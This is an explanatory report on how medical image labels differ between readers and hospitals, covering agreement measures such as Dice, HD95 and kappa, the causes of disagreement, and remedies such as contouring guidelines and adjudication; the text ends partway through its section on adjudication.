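# Label consistency across hospitals in medical image annotation, and how labelling errors affect AI models

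## How medical images are labelled and how agreement is measured

Medical image annotation means marking what a scan, photograph or tissue slide shows, such as where a tumour lies, which lesions are cancerous or how advanced a disease is. Clinicians annotate images to plan treatment and follow patients. Most artificial intelligence (AI) models that read medical images learn to imitate labels made by people. These labels often differ between people and between hospitals, even for the same image.

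Hospitals can differ widely in how they outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For *Evaluation of variability in target volume delineation for newly diagnosed glioblastoma*, Wee, Sung and colleagues (2015) sent the same scans and case notes for nine patients to 15 radiation oncologists, each a brain tumour specialist at a different Korean hospital. Each outlined the gross tumour volume, the visible disease that radiotherapy targets. One patient had a tumour deep in the brain, in the thalamus, from which surgeons had taken only a biopsy. One hospital's outline of it enclosed 16.79 cm³ and another's enclosed 146.65 cm³, nearly nine times as much. The 15 outlines had only 12.16 cm³ in common, while 157.29 cm³ lay inside at least one of them. Some of this variation arose because hospitals followed different conventions. Across the nine patients, about a third of the outlines included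 the swollen tissue around the tumour and the rest left it out.

In this report, a reader is anyone who labels images, whether a radiologist, radiation oncologist, pathologist or trained annotator. A site is a hospital or other institution that contributes images or labels.

### From labels to training and test data

A developer divides labelled images into training images, which the model learns from, and test images, which are kept out of training and used to score the model. In both sets, the reference label is the answer the model should reproduce. A reference label can be one reader's work, a combination of several readers' labels, or the result of adjudication, in which readers discuss a disagreement or a senior colleague decides it. For *TriALS* (2026), a collection of CT scans of liver lesions, a second annotator reviewed every outline and a consultant with more than ten years' experience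 settled disagreements, but labels checked this way may still be wrong.

Training and test labels often come from different people. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in outlining breast tumours on MRI. Its training set covers 1,506 patients in the United States. A model drafted each outline, two clinicians graded the drafts from "good" to "missed", and 16 clinicians from 10 institutions in Europe, Asia and Africa then corrected them, with no further clinical check. The validation and test images came from 574 patients in Poland, Lithuania and Spain. Four clinicians from the hospitals that supplied these images outlined the tumours with a semi-automatic painting tool, after a workshop meant to align their habits. A team's score therefore depends on how well its model finds tumours and, to some unknown degree, on how closely the habits of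 the 16 correctors match those of the four clinicians who outlined the validation and test images.

Researchers who study label errors deliberately train models on one kind of label and test them against another. In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) mostly used datasets in which several readers had labelled each image. They trained models on one reader's label, picked at random for each image, and scored them against a consensus of all the readers.

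### Classification, detection and segmentation

A classification label assigns a whole image a category, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", or a grade of severity. A detection label places a box or a point on each lesion. A segmentation label marks which pixels (or voxels, in three-dimensional images) belong to a structure. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022), a set of recommendations from a large international consortium, treats these as separate problems that need separate measures. It warns that researchers often frame a detection problem as a segmentation problem, and so choose a measure that doesn't show whether a model found every lesion.

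The National Lung Screening Trial was an American study that enrolled patients from 2002 to 2004. *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how three separate teams labelled its scans. For a cancer-risk model called Sybil, two thoracic radiologists working together drew 9,280 boxes, slice by slice, on 970 scans. A box marks a lesion's rough location but not its exact edge, so two readers can agree on every box and still disagree about a tumour's volume. The second team outlined 662 tumours and 53 nodules voxel by voxel, and two more experienced clinicians verified the outlines. On the third team, 20 radiologists worked independently, with at least four reading each case. Only the third team's labels can be used to measure how far readers disagreed, because the other two teams settled on a single label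 before release.

### How two segmentations can differ

Bujotzek and colleagues sort disagreement between segmentations into three forms and give each its own measure.

With **shifted outlines**, both readers mark the same lesion but place its edge differently. Almost all the disagreement in one set of retinal photographs is of this kind. The distance between the outlines measures this disagreement.

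**Missing or extra lesions** occur when one reader marks a lesion that another leaves out. In *Multidisciplinary approach to target volume delineation in locally recurrent rectal cancer*, some radiologists counted a second lesion as tumour and others judged it benign, though their outlines of the recurrence itself looked much alike. Bujotzek and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of each reader's lesions that the other also marked. They count two marks as the same lesion if the overlap is at least a tenth of the area the marks cover together.

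**Confused classes.** Readers agree that something is there but name it differently. On prostate tissue slides, pathologists may mark the same glands as cancer but give them different Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. This confusion is measured as the share of pixels in one disease class that the other label assigns to a different disease class. The prostate slides contained all three forms of disagreement, and agreement was so poor that Bujotzek and colleagues advise caution about any conclusion drawn from the consensus labels.

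Different kinds of disagreement between readers need different fixes. For example, a rule about how wide to draw a lesion's margin does not help when readers disagree about whether the lesion is benign.

### Dice and HD95

The Dice score measures the overlap of two segmentations A and B. It is twice the volume they share, divided by the sum of their volumes:

Dice(A, B) = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

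The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. For the smallest and largest outlines of the thalamic tumour, it could be no higher than 2 × 16.79 / (16.79 + 146.65), or 0.21, even if the small one lay entirely inside the large one.

Dice depends heavily on the size of the structure being outlined. Suppose two readers outline a round tumour as concentric spheres with radii of 10 mm and 11 mm. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, and the constant 4π/3 cancels, so Dice is 2 × 10³ / (10³ + 11³) = 2,000 / 2,331, or 0.86. For a larger tumour with radii of 30 mm and 31 mm, the readers still differ by 1 mm, but Dice is 54,000 / 56,791, or 0.95.

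The same effect appears in real organs. Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, took organ outlines from the MRI scans of 50 people and grew or shrank each by a uniform 1 mm. Dice between the original and altered outlines averaged 0.97 for the liver and 0.72 for the right adrenal gland. Shape also affects the score. The left iliac artery and the left gluteus minimus, a hip muscle, had the same average volume, but the artery scored 0.76 and the muscle 0.89, presumably because a long thin tube has more surface for its volume. Since women's organs are smaller on average, the same error lowered Dice by about 0.03 more in women than in men for small structures.

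This matters when comparing agreement between tumour types, or between hospitals that treat tumours of different sizes. In *Interobserver variability in target volume delineation in definitive radiotherapy*, a study of oesophageal cancer, 16 Chinese centres reached mean Dice scores of 0.79 to 0.86 on the main tumour but only 0.26 to 0.50 on the affected lymph nodes. Some of this gap is expected because the nodes were much smaller. In the first of the three cases, the main tumour averaged 101 cm³ and the nodes 13 cm³. If both were spheres, a 3 mm difference in radius would give Dice scores of roughly 0.85 for the tumour and 0.73 for the nodes. The centres scored 0.50 on the nodes, so size probably explains only part of the gap. In the second case, at least one centre outlined no diseased node, while another outlined 19.4 cm³.

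HD95 measures distance where Dice measures overlap. For every point on the surface of A, find the distance to the nearest point on the surface of B, and take the 95th percentile of those distances. Do the same from B to A, and keep the larger result:

HD95(A, B) = max( P95 of distances from A to B, P95 of distances from B to A )

HD95 is measured in millimetres, and 0 means a near-perfect match. It uses the 95th percentile of the distances between two outlines instead of the maximum, so a single stray spike doesn't determine the score. In the sphere example, HD95 is 1 mm for both the small and the large tumour.

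Dice and HD95 catch different faults, which is a reason to report both. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows five predicted outlines with very different shapes that have the same Dice score but different HD95 values. It also notes that boundary-based measures commonly miss holes inside a structure. HD95 has no natural value when one reader marks nothing, so researchers have to choose one. Bujotzek and colleagues used 1,000.

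Published HD95 values also depend on the software. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined 11 open-source tools, eight of which compute HD95. Some follow the formula above, some pool both sets of distances before taking the percentile, and one averages the two percentiles. They ran the tools on 1,559 pairs of organ outlines by two clinical experts. Values from the tool that averages the percentiles were a mean of 1.8 mm lower than those from their reference tool, and 115 mm lower for one pair. A difference of a millimetre or two between papers may therefore be due to the software rather than the readers.

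Averages over many scans can also hide disagreement about which lesions exist. For *TriALS*, two abdominal radiologists independently outlined liver lesions on 16 scans taken with contrast dye and 16 without. Mean Dice was 0.742 with dye and 0.574 without, but the standard deviations were 0.443 and 0.490, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with those means. Most scans must therefore have scored near 0 or near 1. A score near 0 means that the radiologists marked different places, or that only one of them marked anything. On the scans without dye, only a third of the lesions that one radiologist marked matched the other's marks, which served as the reference.

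### A reader against their own earlier work

Disagreement between two readers includes each reader's own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency separately, the same reader has to label the same image again after enough time to forget it. In *Intra- and inter-operator variability in MRI-based manual segmentation of HCC lesions* (Covert, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022), three radiologists outlined 20 liver tumours, and two of them repeated the task in two further sessions a month apart. The mean Dice score was 0.79 between outlines by different radiologists and 0.85 between outlines by the same radiologist at different sessions.

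So a good part of the shortfall from 1 remained even when readers were compared only with themselves. The conditions also favoured agreement, because the organisers told the radiologists roughly where each tumour lay and which images to draw on, which left little room for missed lesions. Wee and colleagues collected one outline per hospital for each patient, so their study cannot show how much a doctor's second outline would have differed from the first.

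### Kappa

For categories, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of images on which two readers give the same answer. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader kept their own proportions of positives and negatives but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two readers.

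Suppose two readers classify 100 scans as positive or negative and agree on 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Scans each reader calls positive | Both positive | Both negative | Disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 15 of 100 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 | 0.22 |

When positives are rare, two readers who mostly answer "negative" will often agree by chance, so the same 80% agreement gives a lower kappa. This is reasonable up to a point, since the readers in the lower row agree on only 5 positive scans and disagree on 20. But a screening clinic and a cancer centre whose readers agree equally often could report very different kappas only because their patients differ.

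Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found the effect in real data from veterinary examinations. Two examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding and agreed on 53 (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the eyes were fit. When the researchers rebalanced the fit and unfit eyes on which the examiners agreed, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. They recommend reporting kappa alongside other figures, such as separate agreement for positive and negative cases. In the original data, agreement was 94% for fit eyes and 22% for unfit ones.

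They also call the usual verbal scales, on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, somewhat arbitrary. The brain tumour study supports this view. Wee and colleagues computed kappa voxel by voxel across the 15 hospitals and got 0.53 for the thalamic tumour, which counts as moderate agreement even though the tumour's labelled volume varied almost ninefold.

Researchers can also use kappa to choose which images enter a dataset. In *Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* (2026), four pathologists marked tumour on tissue images, and the researchers excluded images from the main dataset if their Fleiss' kappa was below 0.3 for one cancer type or 0.4 for the other. In one difficult image, two pathologists marked areas that did not overlap with those the other two marked. Removing such images makes the labels cleaner, but probably also makes the task easier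 than the one pathologists face.

### What a segmentation network learns from its labels

Many of the models that outline tumours are based on U-Net, a neural network that shrinks an image in steps to capture its broad layout, then enlarges it again while restoring fine detail from the earlier steps. For each pixel, it outputs a probability for each class, such as tumour or background. Training repeatedly compares these probabilities with the reference label, computes an error, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. nnU-Net automates the setup, choosing the image resolution, the size of the training patches and other settings to suit the dataset. None of these steps checks whether the label is correct for the patient. If every training outline is 2 mm too wide, the network lowers its error by drawing outlines 2 mm too wide. If similar-looking pixels have conflicting labels,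 the most common per-pixel error measure, cross-entropy, pushes the output towards the proportion of labels in each class. For example, if three-quarters of the labels for such pixels are tumour, the predicted tumour probability ends up near 0.75.

### Four views of what to do

Researchers and clinicians draw different conclusions from this disagreement. Some think each image has one correct label, which can be found through stricter protocols, adjudication or a statistical combination of several readers' labels. Others want to keep every reader's label, because disagreement among competent readers is evidence of how ambiguous the image is. A third group thinks a model can measure and allow for each hospital's labelling style, the consistent way its readers draw or assign labels. Still others argue that imperfect labels are good enough, because a network trained on many of them can become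 more accurate than the labels.

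## Why readers and hospitals label the same disease differently

Which of these views is right depends partly on why the labels differ. Some causes vary from image to image, such as a tumour's faint edge, where extra readers can average out the disagreement. Others affect every image a hospital labels, such as its written rules or drawing software. Adding readers from the same hospital won't remove the effect of a rule they all follow.

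### Faint and gradual edges

Gliomas are brain tumours that grow into the tissue around them, so on a scan they often have no clear edge. Each voxel also averages the tissue inside it, so voxels on a border have an in-between brightness even where the real border is sharp. In *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark (BRATS)*, Menze, Jakab and colleagues (2015) give both effects as reasons why experts' outlines vary.

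Readers agree more where the edge is clear. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Fully-automatic Segmentation Method for Longitudinal Brain Tumor Volumetry*, two raters outlined brain tumours at 64 time points, giving 50 intervals between consecutive scans. They disagreed about the trend in volume in 4 intervals for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye and appears bright, and in 13 for the abnormal tissue that does not take up dye.

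Some diseased tissue has no precise edge. On CT without contrast dye, brain tissue damaged by a recent stroke blends gradually into healthy tissue, and the image is noisy. *USE-Evaluator* (2022) describes such scans segmented by three experts. On one scan, an expert marked nothing.

These disagreements arise one case at a time, and readers at any hospital would face them.

### Image quality and display settings

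*Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared outlines that several clinicians had drawn on prostate MRI, retinal photographs and spinal cord MRI. It measured the disputed area, meaning pixels that at least one clinician included and at least one left out. This area was often wider where the image was nearly uniform or noisy. On the prostate images, it was up to 80% wider than average along one part of the outline. Image texture didn't explain all the disagreement. Clinicians agreed poorly on the long, thin horns of the spinal cord's grey matter, where the texture hardly changed, so the shape itself may have been hard to draw. The study excluded tumours, whose position varies from patient to patient.

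An old scanner affects all of a hospital's images, whereas movement during a scan spoils only one. The BRATS scans came from four centres with scanners of different makes and field strengths, and some scans had slices 1 mm thick while others had 6 mm slices.

Display settings can also lead readers to label the same scan differently. A scan holds more levels of brightness than a screen can usefully show, so readers choose which range to display, and a faint rim can appear or vanish depending on that choice. Similarly, under the BRATS protocol, readers marked the part of the tumour that takes up dye by choosing a brightness threshold by eye for each patient. Two readers who chose different thresholds would have produced different outlines from the same image.

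### Training and experience

Inexperience seems to explain less of the disagreement over outlines than one might expect. In *Glioblastoma Surgery Imaging–Reporting and Data System*, eight raters, some expert and some novice, outlined glioblastomas in 20 patients from one hospital. The experts' Dice scores against the reference label averaged only 1 to 2% higher than the novices', while scores for individual patients varied much more from rater to rater. Still, *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) lists experience, along with institutional and national standards, among the influences on the quality of outlines.

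If all of a hospital's trainees learn from one senior colleague, they probably pick up that colleague's way of drawing outlines, and the whole site then shares it. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025) describes how trainees worked one-to-one with faculty members for the 2025 BraTS competition. Fourteen of the trainees rated their familiarity with segmentation software at 6 on average beforehand and 8.9 afterwards. These ratings measure their confidence, not how well their labels agreed with anyone else's.

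### Written instructions

The Korean hospitals differed on whether to include swollen tissue around a glioblastoma because they followed different conventions. Each hospital applies its convention to every patient, so all of its labels shift in the same direction.

Instructions can also be too coarse. In 2012 the BRATS organisers asked for two labels, "edema" (swelling) and "core". At that year's workshop it became clear that "core" covered structures that looked very different on the scans. The organisers then had all the training data relabelled with four classes.

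Labelling instructions that suit one group of patients may not suit another. Piffer, Buchner and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation*, adapted the BraTS rules for children, whose tumours often have little or no swelling around them. They replaced the swelling label with one for the region that is bright on T2-weighted MRI, and also marked the part that takes up dye and any cysts. If a developer combined their data with adult BraTS data, the label "whole tumour" would have two definitions, even if every reader had followed the rules.

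### Clinical purpose

Readers can agree closely on the size of tumours but much less on how many there are. *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* compared two readers who looked for cancer that had spread to the brain, and a third, a neuroradiologist, reviewed the lesions on which they differed. Both readers found 279 of the 353 metastases, and their size measurements of these agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Only one reader found each of the other 74, which had a median largest diameter of 3.0 mm. These small lesions mattered, because 12 of them grew by more than 20% by the next follow-up.

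Outlines drawn for radiotherapy can include more than the visible tumour. Doctors first outline the gross tumour volume, then enlarge it into a clinical target volume, which includes nearby tissue that may hold cancer cells too sparse to see. In *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, Heggebø, Hellebust and colleagues (2026) describe a patient with a slow-growing glioma for whom five experts agreed on a gross tumour volume of 77 cm³ and a clinical target volume of 212 cm³. A hospital that mistakenly exported the clinical target volume as its "tumour" label would supply an outline almost three times too large.

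### Access to the patient's other records

A reader who knows what the surgeon found, or has seen an earlier scan, may interpret an ambiguous shadow differently from one who sees a single image. *Multidisciplinary approach to target volume delineation in locally recurrent rectal cancer* tested how seeing a radiologist's outline affects the outlines that radiation oncologists draw. Eight radiologists outlined 14 tumours. Twelve radiation oncologists then produced 82 outlines without seeing the radiologists' work and 75 after seeing it. No reader consistently differed from the others across the 14 cases, which suggests that the cases caused more of the disagreement than individual habits did.

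Seeing a colleague's labels can also make readers agree for reasons that have little to do with the disease. *Simultaneous lesion and brain segmentation in multiple sclerosis using deep neural networks* reports that in one multiple sclerosis dataset, two raters reached a Dice score of 0.90 with each other, apparently because they had communicated, while every other pair scored below 0.75.

Hospitals differ in which patient records they hold and in whether staff read them before drawing outlines. Studies of agreement usually remove this difference. In the PRO-GLIO exercise, for example, every centre received the same scans and the same short history, so its results can't show how much unequal access to records would add to disagreement.

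### Drawing software

Programs differ in how they turn a reader's clicks into an outline. In *Defining ground truth for prostate segmentation of transrectal ultrasound images* (2025), four urologists placed points by hand along the edge of the prostate on 100 ultrasound scans, and software fitted a surface to the points. The average distance between different readers' outlines was 2.6 mm with one type of surface model and 1.5 mm with a more flexible one. The more flexible model also reduced the distance between a reader's own repeated attempts from 2.2 mm to 1.0 mm.

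Shortcuts also affect the labels. The BRATS readers outlined every third slice, let software fill in the slices between, and corrected the result by eye, which took about an hour per patient. Piffer and colleagues found that when readers drew only on horizontal slices, the outlines looked ragged from the front or the side, which they call the "Christmas tree effect". Departments tend to use one program for all their patients, so its quirks usually affect a whole site. Readers on a shared project can also use their own programs, as the clinicians who labelled the spinal cord images did.

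### How much readers disagree on different tasks

Radiologists and seven radiographers in Bern, Debrecen and Boston labelled the BRATS brain tumour scans. Four raters outlined each of 30 scans, and three outlined each of another 15. Menze and colleagues calculated the Dice overlap score for every pair of raters. The median was 0.87 for the whole tumour, including swelling. For the tumour core it was 0.94 in fast-growing gliomas but 0.82 in slow-growing ones, which usually lack the bright, dye-enhanced areas that help raters outline the core. For the dye-enhanced part alone, the median was 0.77. On the harder tasks the standard deviation was 0.10 or more, so agreement between some pairs was well below the median.

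In Piffer and colleagues' smaller study of children, two radiologists each outlined tumours in the same 20 patients from a Zurich hospital, then repeated the work later. The table gives median Dice scores.

| Tumour type | Whole tumour, same reader | Whole tumour, two readers | Dye-enhanced part, same reader | Dye-enhanced part, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medulloblastoma | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
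| Ependymoma | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| High-grade or diffuse midline glioma | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Low-grade glioma | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Other | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

For the whole tumour, readers agreed with each other almost as well as with their own earlier work, so much of the disagreement must come from inconsistency that each reader would show alone. The figures for the dye-enhanced part are much less stable. In high-grade gliomas, readers matched each other better than they matched their own earlier work, but this is probably chance, because the study had only 20 patients spread over five groups. Piffer and colleagues say that readers differed little on brightly enhancing tumours and much more on faintly enhancing ones.

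The prostate gland is always present and has a fairly clear border. In *Reference standard for the evaluation of automatic segmentation algorithms* (2023), seven radiologists outlined it on 40 MRI scans. The Dice score between two readers averaged 0.919 for the whole gland and 0.876 for the transition zone, the inner part of the gland.

Radiologists can disagree about whether a prostate lesion exists at all. In *Expected impact of MRI-related interreader variability on ProScreen prostate cancer screening trial*, nine radiologists at two centres each read the MRI scans of the same 100 men. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 on whether there was any lesion and 0.60 on lesions rated 4 or 5 on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion. The share of cancers detected varied widely, from 62% for one radiologist to 96% for another. Of the 100 men, 89 had cancer, a far higher proportion than a screening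 programme would see, so these kappas may not apply to screening.

In Gleason grading of prostate cancer, pattern 3 means separate, well-formed glands, pattern 4 means fused or poorly formed ones, and in pattern 5 the cells no longer form glands. Tissue changes gradually along this scale, so pathologists have to judge where pattern 3 ends and pattern 4 begins. The ProScreen researchers counted a cancer as clinically significant from grade group 2 upwards, the lowest grade group that includes pattern 4. Two pathologists can therefore mark exactly the same glands but disagree about their pattern, and so about whether the patient has a significant cancer. Bujotzek and colleagues found this confusion of classes on their prostate slides.

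**Lung nodules.** The LIDC-IDRI database holds 1,018 chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. Seven academic centres and eight medical imaging companies assembled it, according to *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*. Four radiologists read each scan, and *CNN models discriminating between pulmonary micro-nodules and non-nodules from CT images* reports that they came from different institutions.

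Four radiologists read each scan in two rounds. In the first, each worked alone and sorted lesions into nodules of at least 3 mm, nodules under 3 mm, and other lesions of at least 3 mm. In the second, each reviewed their own marks alongside the other three radiologists' anonymized marks and made a final decision, without having to agree with the others. They outlined only the nodules they judged to be 3 mm or larger.

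Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 928 (34.7%) that way. For the rest, at least one radiologist withheld that label even after a chance to see a colleague's mark, so oversight can't explain much of the disagreement. Some of it comes from the size limit, because a nodule that one radiologist measured at 3.1 mm and another at 2.9 mm counts as a disagreement even though both saw it.

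The PRO-GLIO trial gave its centres in Norway and Sweden a written protocol and asked them to outline radiotherapy targets in the same patients. Ten centres returned outlines for the first patient, and eight centres returned ten outlines for the second. The gross tumour volume ranged from 24 to 75 cm³ in the first patient and from 27 to 124 cm³ in the second. Heggebø and colleagues compared the outlines with the consensus of five experts and found median Dice scores of 0.85 and 0.86 for the gross tumour volume, and 0.92 in both patients for the clinical target volume.

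Dice was higher for the clinical target because it is much larger than the gross tumour, not because doctors placed its edge more consistently. The edges were about equally far apart for both. Median HD95 was 5.9 mm for the gross tumour and 5.4 mm for the clinical target in the first patient, and 5.2 mm and 6.5 mm in the second.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Radiotherapy quality assurance program of ongoing clinical trial*, asked ten Korean centres to follow their usual practice instead of the trial protocol for patients with recurrent ovarian cancer. Mean Dice for the gross tumour, measured against a reference from the trial's lead centre, was 0.46 for a diseased lymph node and 0.52 for clearly visible lung metastases. It fell to 0.20 for deposits scattered through the abdomen and 0.005 for deposits around the liver. The tumours in this trial and PRO-GLIO differ too much to attribute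 the whole gap between the trials to the PRO-GLIO protocol, and small targets also lower Dice.

Published agreement scores may also leave out the worst disagreements. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* (2024) reports agreement between readers on tumours before and during radiotherapy. Its scores exclude the patients for whom readers disagreed so strongly that the organisers kept only the senior doctor's outline.

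### Disagreement within a hospital and between hospitals

Very few studies show how much of this disagreement belongs to the hospital and how much to the individual reader. A simple model shows what a study would need. Suppose the logarithm of the volume that a reader draws for a tumour is the sum of a typical value for that tumour, a hospital effect, a reader effect and an error that changes each time. Call the variances of the last three σ²_site, σ²_reader and σ²_repeat. The expected squared difference between two outlines of the same tumour is then:

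- one reader, twice: 2σ²_repeat
- two readers at one hospital: 2(σ²_reader + σ²_repeat)
- two readers at different hospitals: 2(σ²_site + σ²_reader + σ²_repeat)

To separate variation between hospitals (σ²_site) from variation between readers, researchers need at least two readers at each of several hospitals, all labelling the same images. Piffer and colleagues compared readers with themselves and with each other, but only on one hospital's patients. Wee and colleagues had one reader per hospital, so any difference between hospitals could also be a difference between readers. Menze and colleagues had raters in three cities but pooled all pairs of raters, and the ProScreen researchers calculated a single kappa for nine radiologists across two centres.

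Studies of radiotherapy software have the same problem. Darby and colleagues list 17 studies from 2007 to 2023, and only three clearly drew readers from more than one institution. One had eight readers from eight institutions, one had 11 from 11, and one had eight from seven, so only one institution in these three studies supplied a second reader.

Two studies give some indirect evidence of hospital effects. In PRO-GLIO, the expert group's consensus was larger than the median outline from the other centres for 17 of 21 structures in one patient and 19 of 21 in the other. If the differences were random, the consensus should have been larger about half the time. The experts came from two hospitals, so the excess may reflect those hospitals' habits, although the meeting where they settled the outlines could also have widened them. In the ovarian cancer exercise, one centre scored almost zero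 on all four patients, including on the lung metastases, for which eight of the other nine centres scored above 0.4. An error that recurs on every patient is unlikely to be a one-off drawing mistake. Park and colleagues do not identify the cause, and a technical fault is possible because each centre loaded and aligned the scans in its own planning system.

Dataset publishers often don't report how much their annotators disagreed. *Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* surveyed the 18 segmentation competitions at MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Each competition provided a single label per image, although several people had shared the labelling in 16 of them. Only six of those 16 reported any measure of disagreement between annotators, and one of the six reported only that tumour volumes could differ by 5 to 30%.

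## The case for one correct label, set by protocol, adjudication or statistics

Many clinicians and researchers who build reference labels reason that a tumour occupies a definite region of the body, so if two outlines of it differ, at least one is wrong. They treat each outline as a measurement with some error, and see reducing that error as the sensible response to disagreement. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) describes the usual statistical methods as assuming that there is a true segmentation that nobody observes, and that each reader supplies a noisy observation of it.

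A single label also has practical advantages. A radiotherapy machine treats one volume, and a drug trial that tracks a tumour's growth needs one size at each visit. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a recommendation from the European Society of Radiology and the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, advises researchers to collect as many manual outlines as possible and combine them into "a single statistical ground truth".

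Glioma cells can spread beyond anything visible on MRI, so a scan may not show the tumour's true edge. People who believe in one correct label can accept this and still maintain that some outlines are closer to the truth than others. They differ over how to find the best one.

### Contouring guidelines, atlases and central review

A contouring guideline is a set of written rules about which tissue belongs inside an outline, and an atlas shows the rules applied to example scans. Both address disagreements that averaging over more readers can't remove. The Korean hospitals that included the swelling around a glioblastoma would probably have agreed much better with those that left it out if all had followed one rule. According to He, NRG Oncology, an American group that runs cancer trials, has used STAPLE, a statistical method explained below, to help build its atlases.

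Annotators who follow the same rule about which tissue to include can still disagree about where that tissue ends. The centres in the PRO-GLIO trial had a written protocol, yet the largest gross tumour volume drawn for each patient was more than three times the smallest.

Trials therefore check the readers as well. In a qualification exercise, every centre outlines the same test patients and the organisers compare the results with a reference. In the Korean ovarian cancer exercise, one centre scored almost zero on all four patients, a problem that a guideline alone would not have revealed. In central review, experts at the lead centre check other hospitals' outlines and return those that break the protocol. The European recommendation also calls for regular training.

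Central review makes everyone's labels resemble the reviewers'. In PRO-GLIO, the experts' consensus outline was larger than the median outline from the other centres for most structures. Their review would correct a common habit of drawing too small if they were right, but would spread their error to every hospital if they were wrong. Agreement between hospitals would improve either way, so better agreement isn't evidence that the experts were right.

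### Instructions with text and instructions with pictures

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested what labelling instructions should contain in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*. They had 864 annotators outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images from operations. Of these, 156 worked for four professional labelling companies and 708 were freelancers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw one of three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text that added counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with example pictures.

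The longer text did not help. Severe errors (annotations that scored zero) rose by a median of 0.4% across the five providers, and median Dice did not change. Adding pictures cut severe errors at every provider, by 14% to 52%, with a median of 34%. But among annotators who found the instrument, the type of instruction made no significant difference to Dice, so the pictures helped people recognise what to mark but did little to change where they drew the edge.

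If the same held for tumours, example images would help most with missed or extra lesions and least with shifted outlines. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the annotators were not doctors and were labelling metal instruments, which have sharp edges.

Two years later, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, compared better instructions with the usual alternative of having a second person check the work. They analysed 57,648 segmented images by 924 annotators, with 34 checkers at the four companies. When staff had the longer instructions, with or without pictures, checking left median Dice unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Improving the instructions for the first annotator helped far more. Checking did help with some difficult images, such as those with underexposed or overlapping instruments, so a project could reserve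 its checkers for these.

The set with pictures contained 961 words and the longer text 446, so annotators who saw pictures also had more to read. But the extra words probably don't explain the improvement, since going from 168 words to 446 hadn't helped.

Outsiders can rarely see which rules a dataset's readers followed. In the 2022 study, 76% of the competitions registered over two years with the MICCAI Society, the field's largest international body, did not report their labelling instructions.

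### Adjudication

Some disagreements remain even with good instructions, and adjudication settles them case by case. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied this in diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*. Doctors grade the disease from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny, easily missed bulge in a blood vessel.

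Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but did not join the discussion. Of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade, 210 showed moderate or worse disease according to the specialists' consensus. The table shows the share of these 210 that the graders identified before any discussion.

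| Graders | Each grader alone | Majority vote of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 83.8% |

Voting caught many of the cases that individuals missed, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210. Across all images, discussion raised the majority's grade in 97 cases and lowered it in 16, as one would expect if graders tend to overlook things. When only one of three graders notices a microaneurysm, a vote discards the observation, but in a discussion that grader can point it out. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, and attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms and 39 to confusion over dust spots and other camera artefacts.

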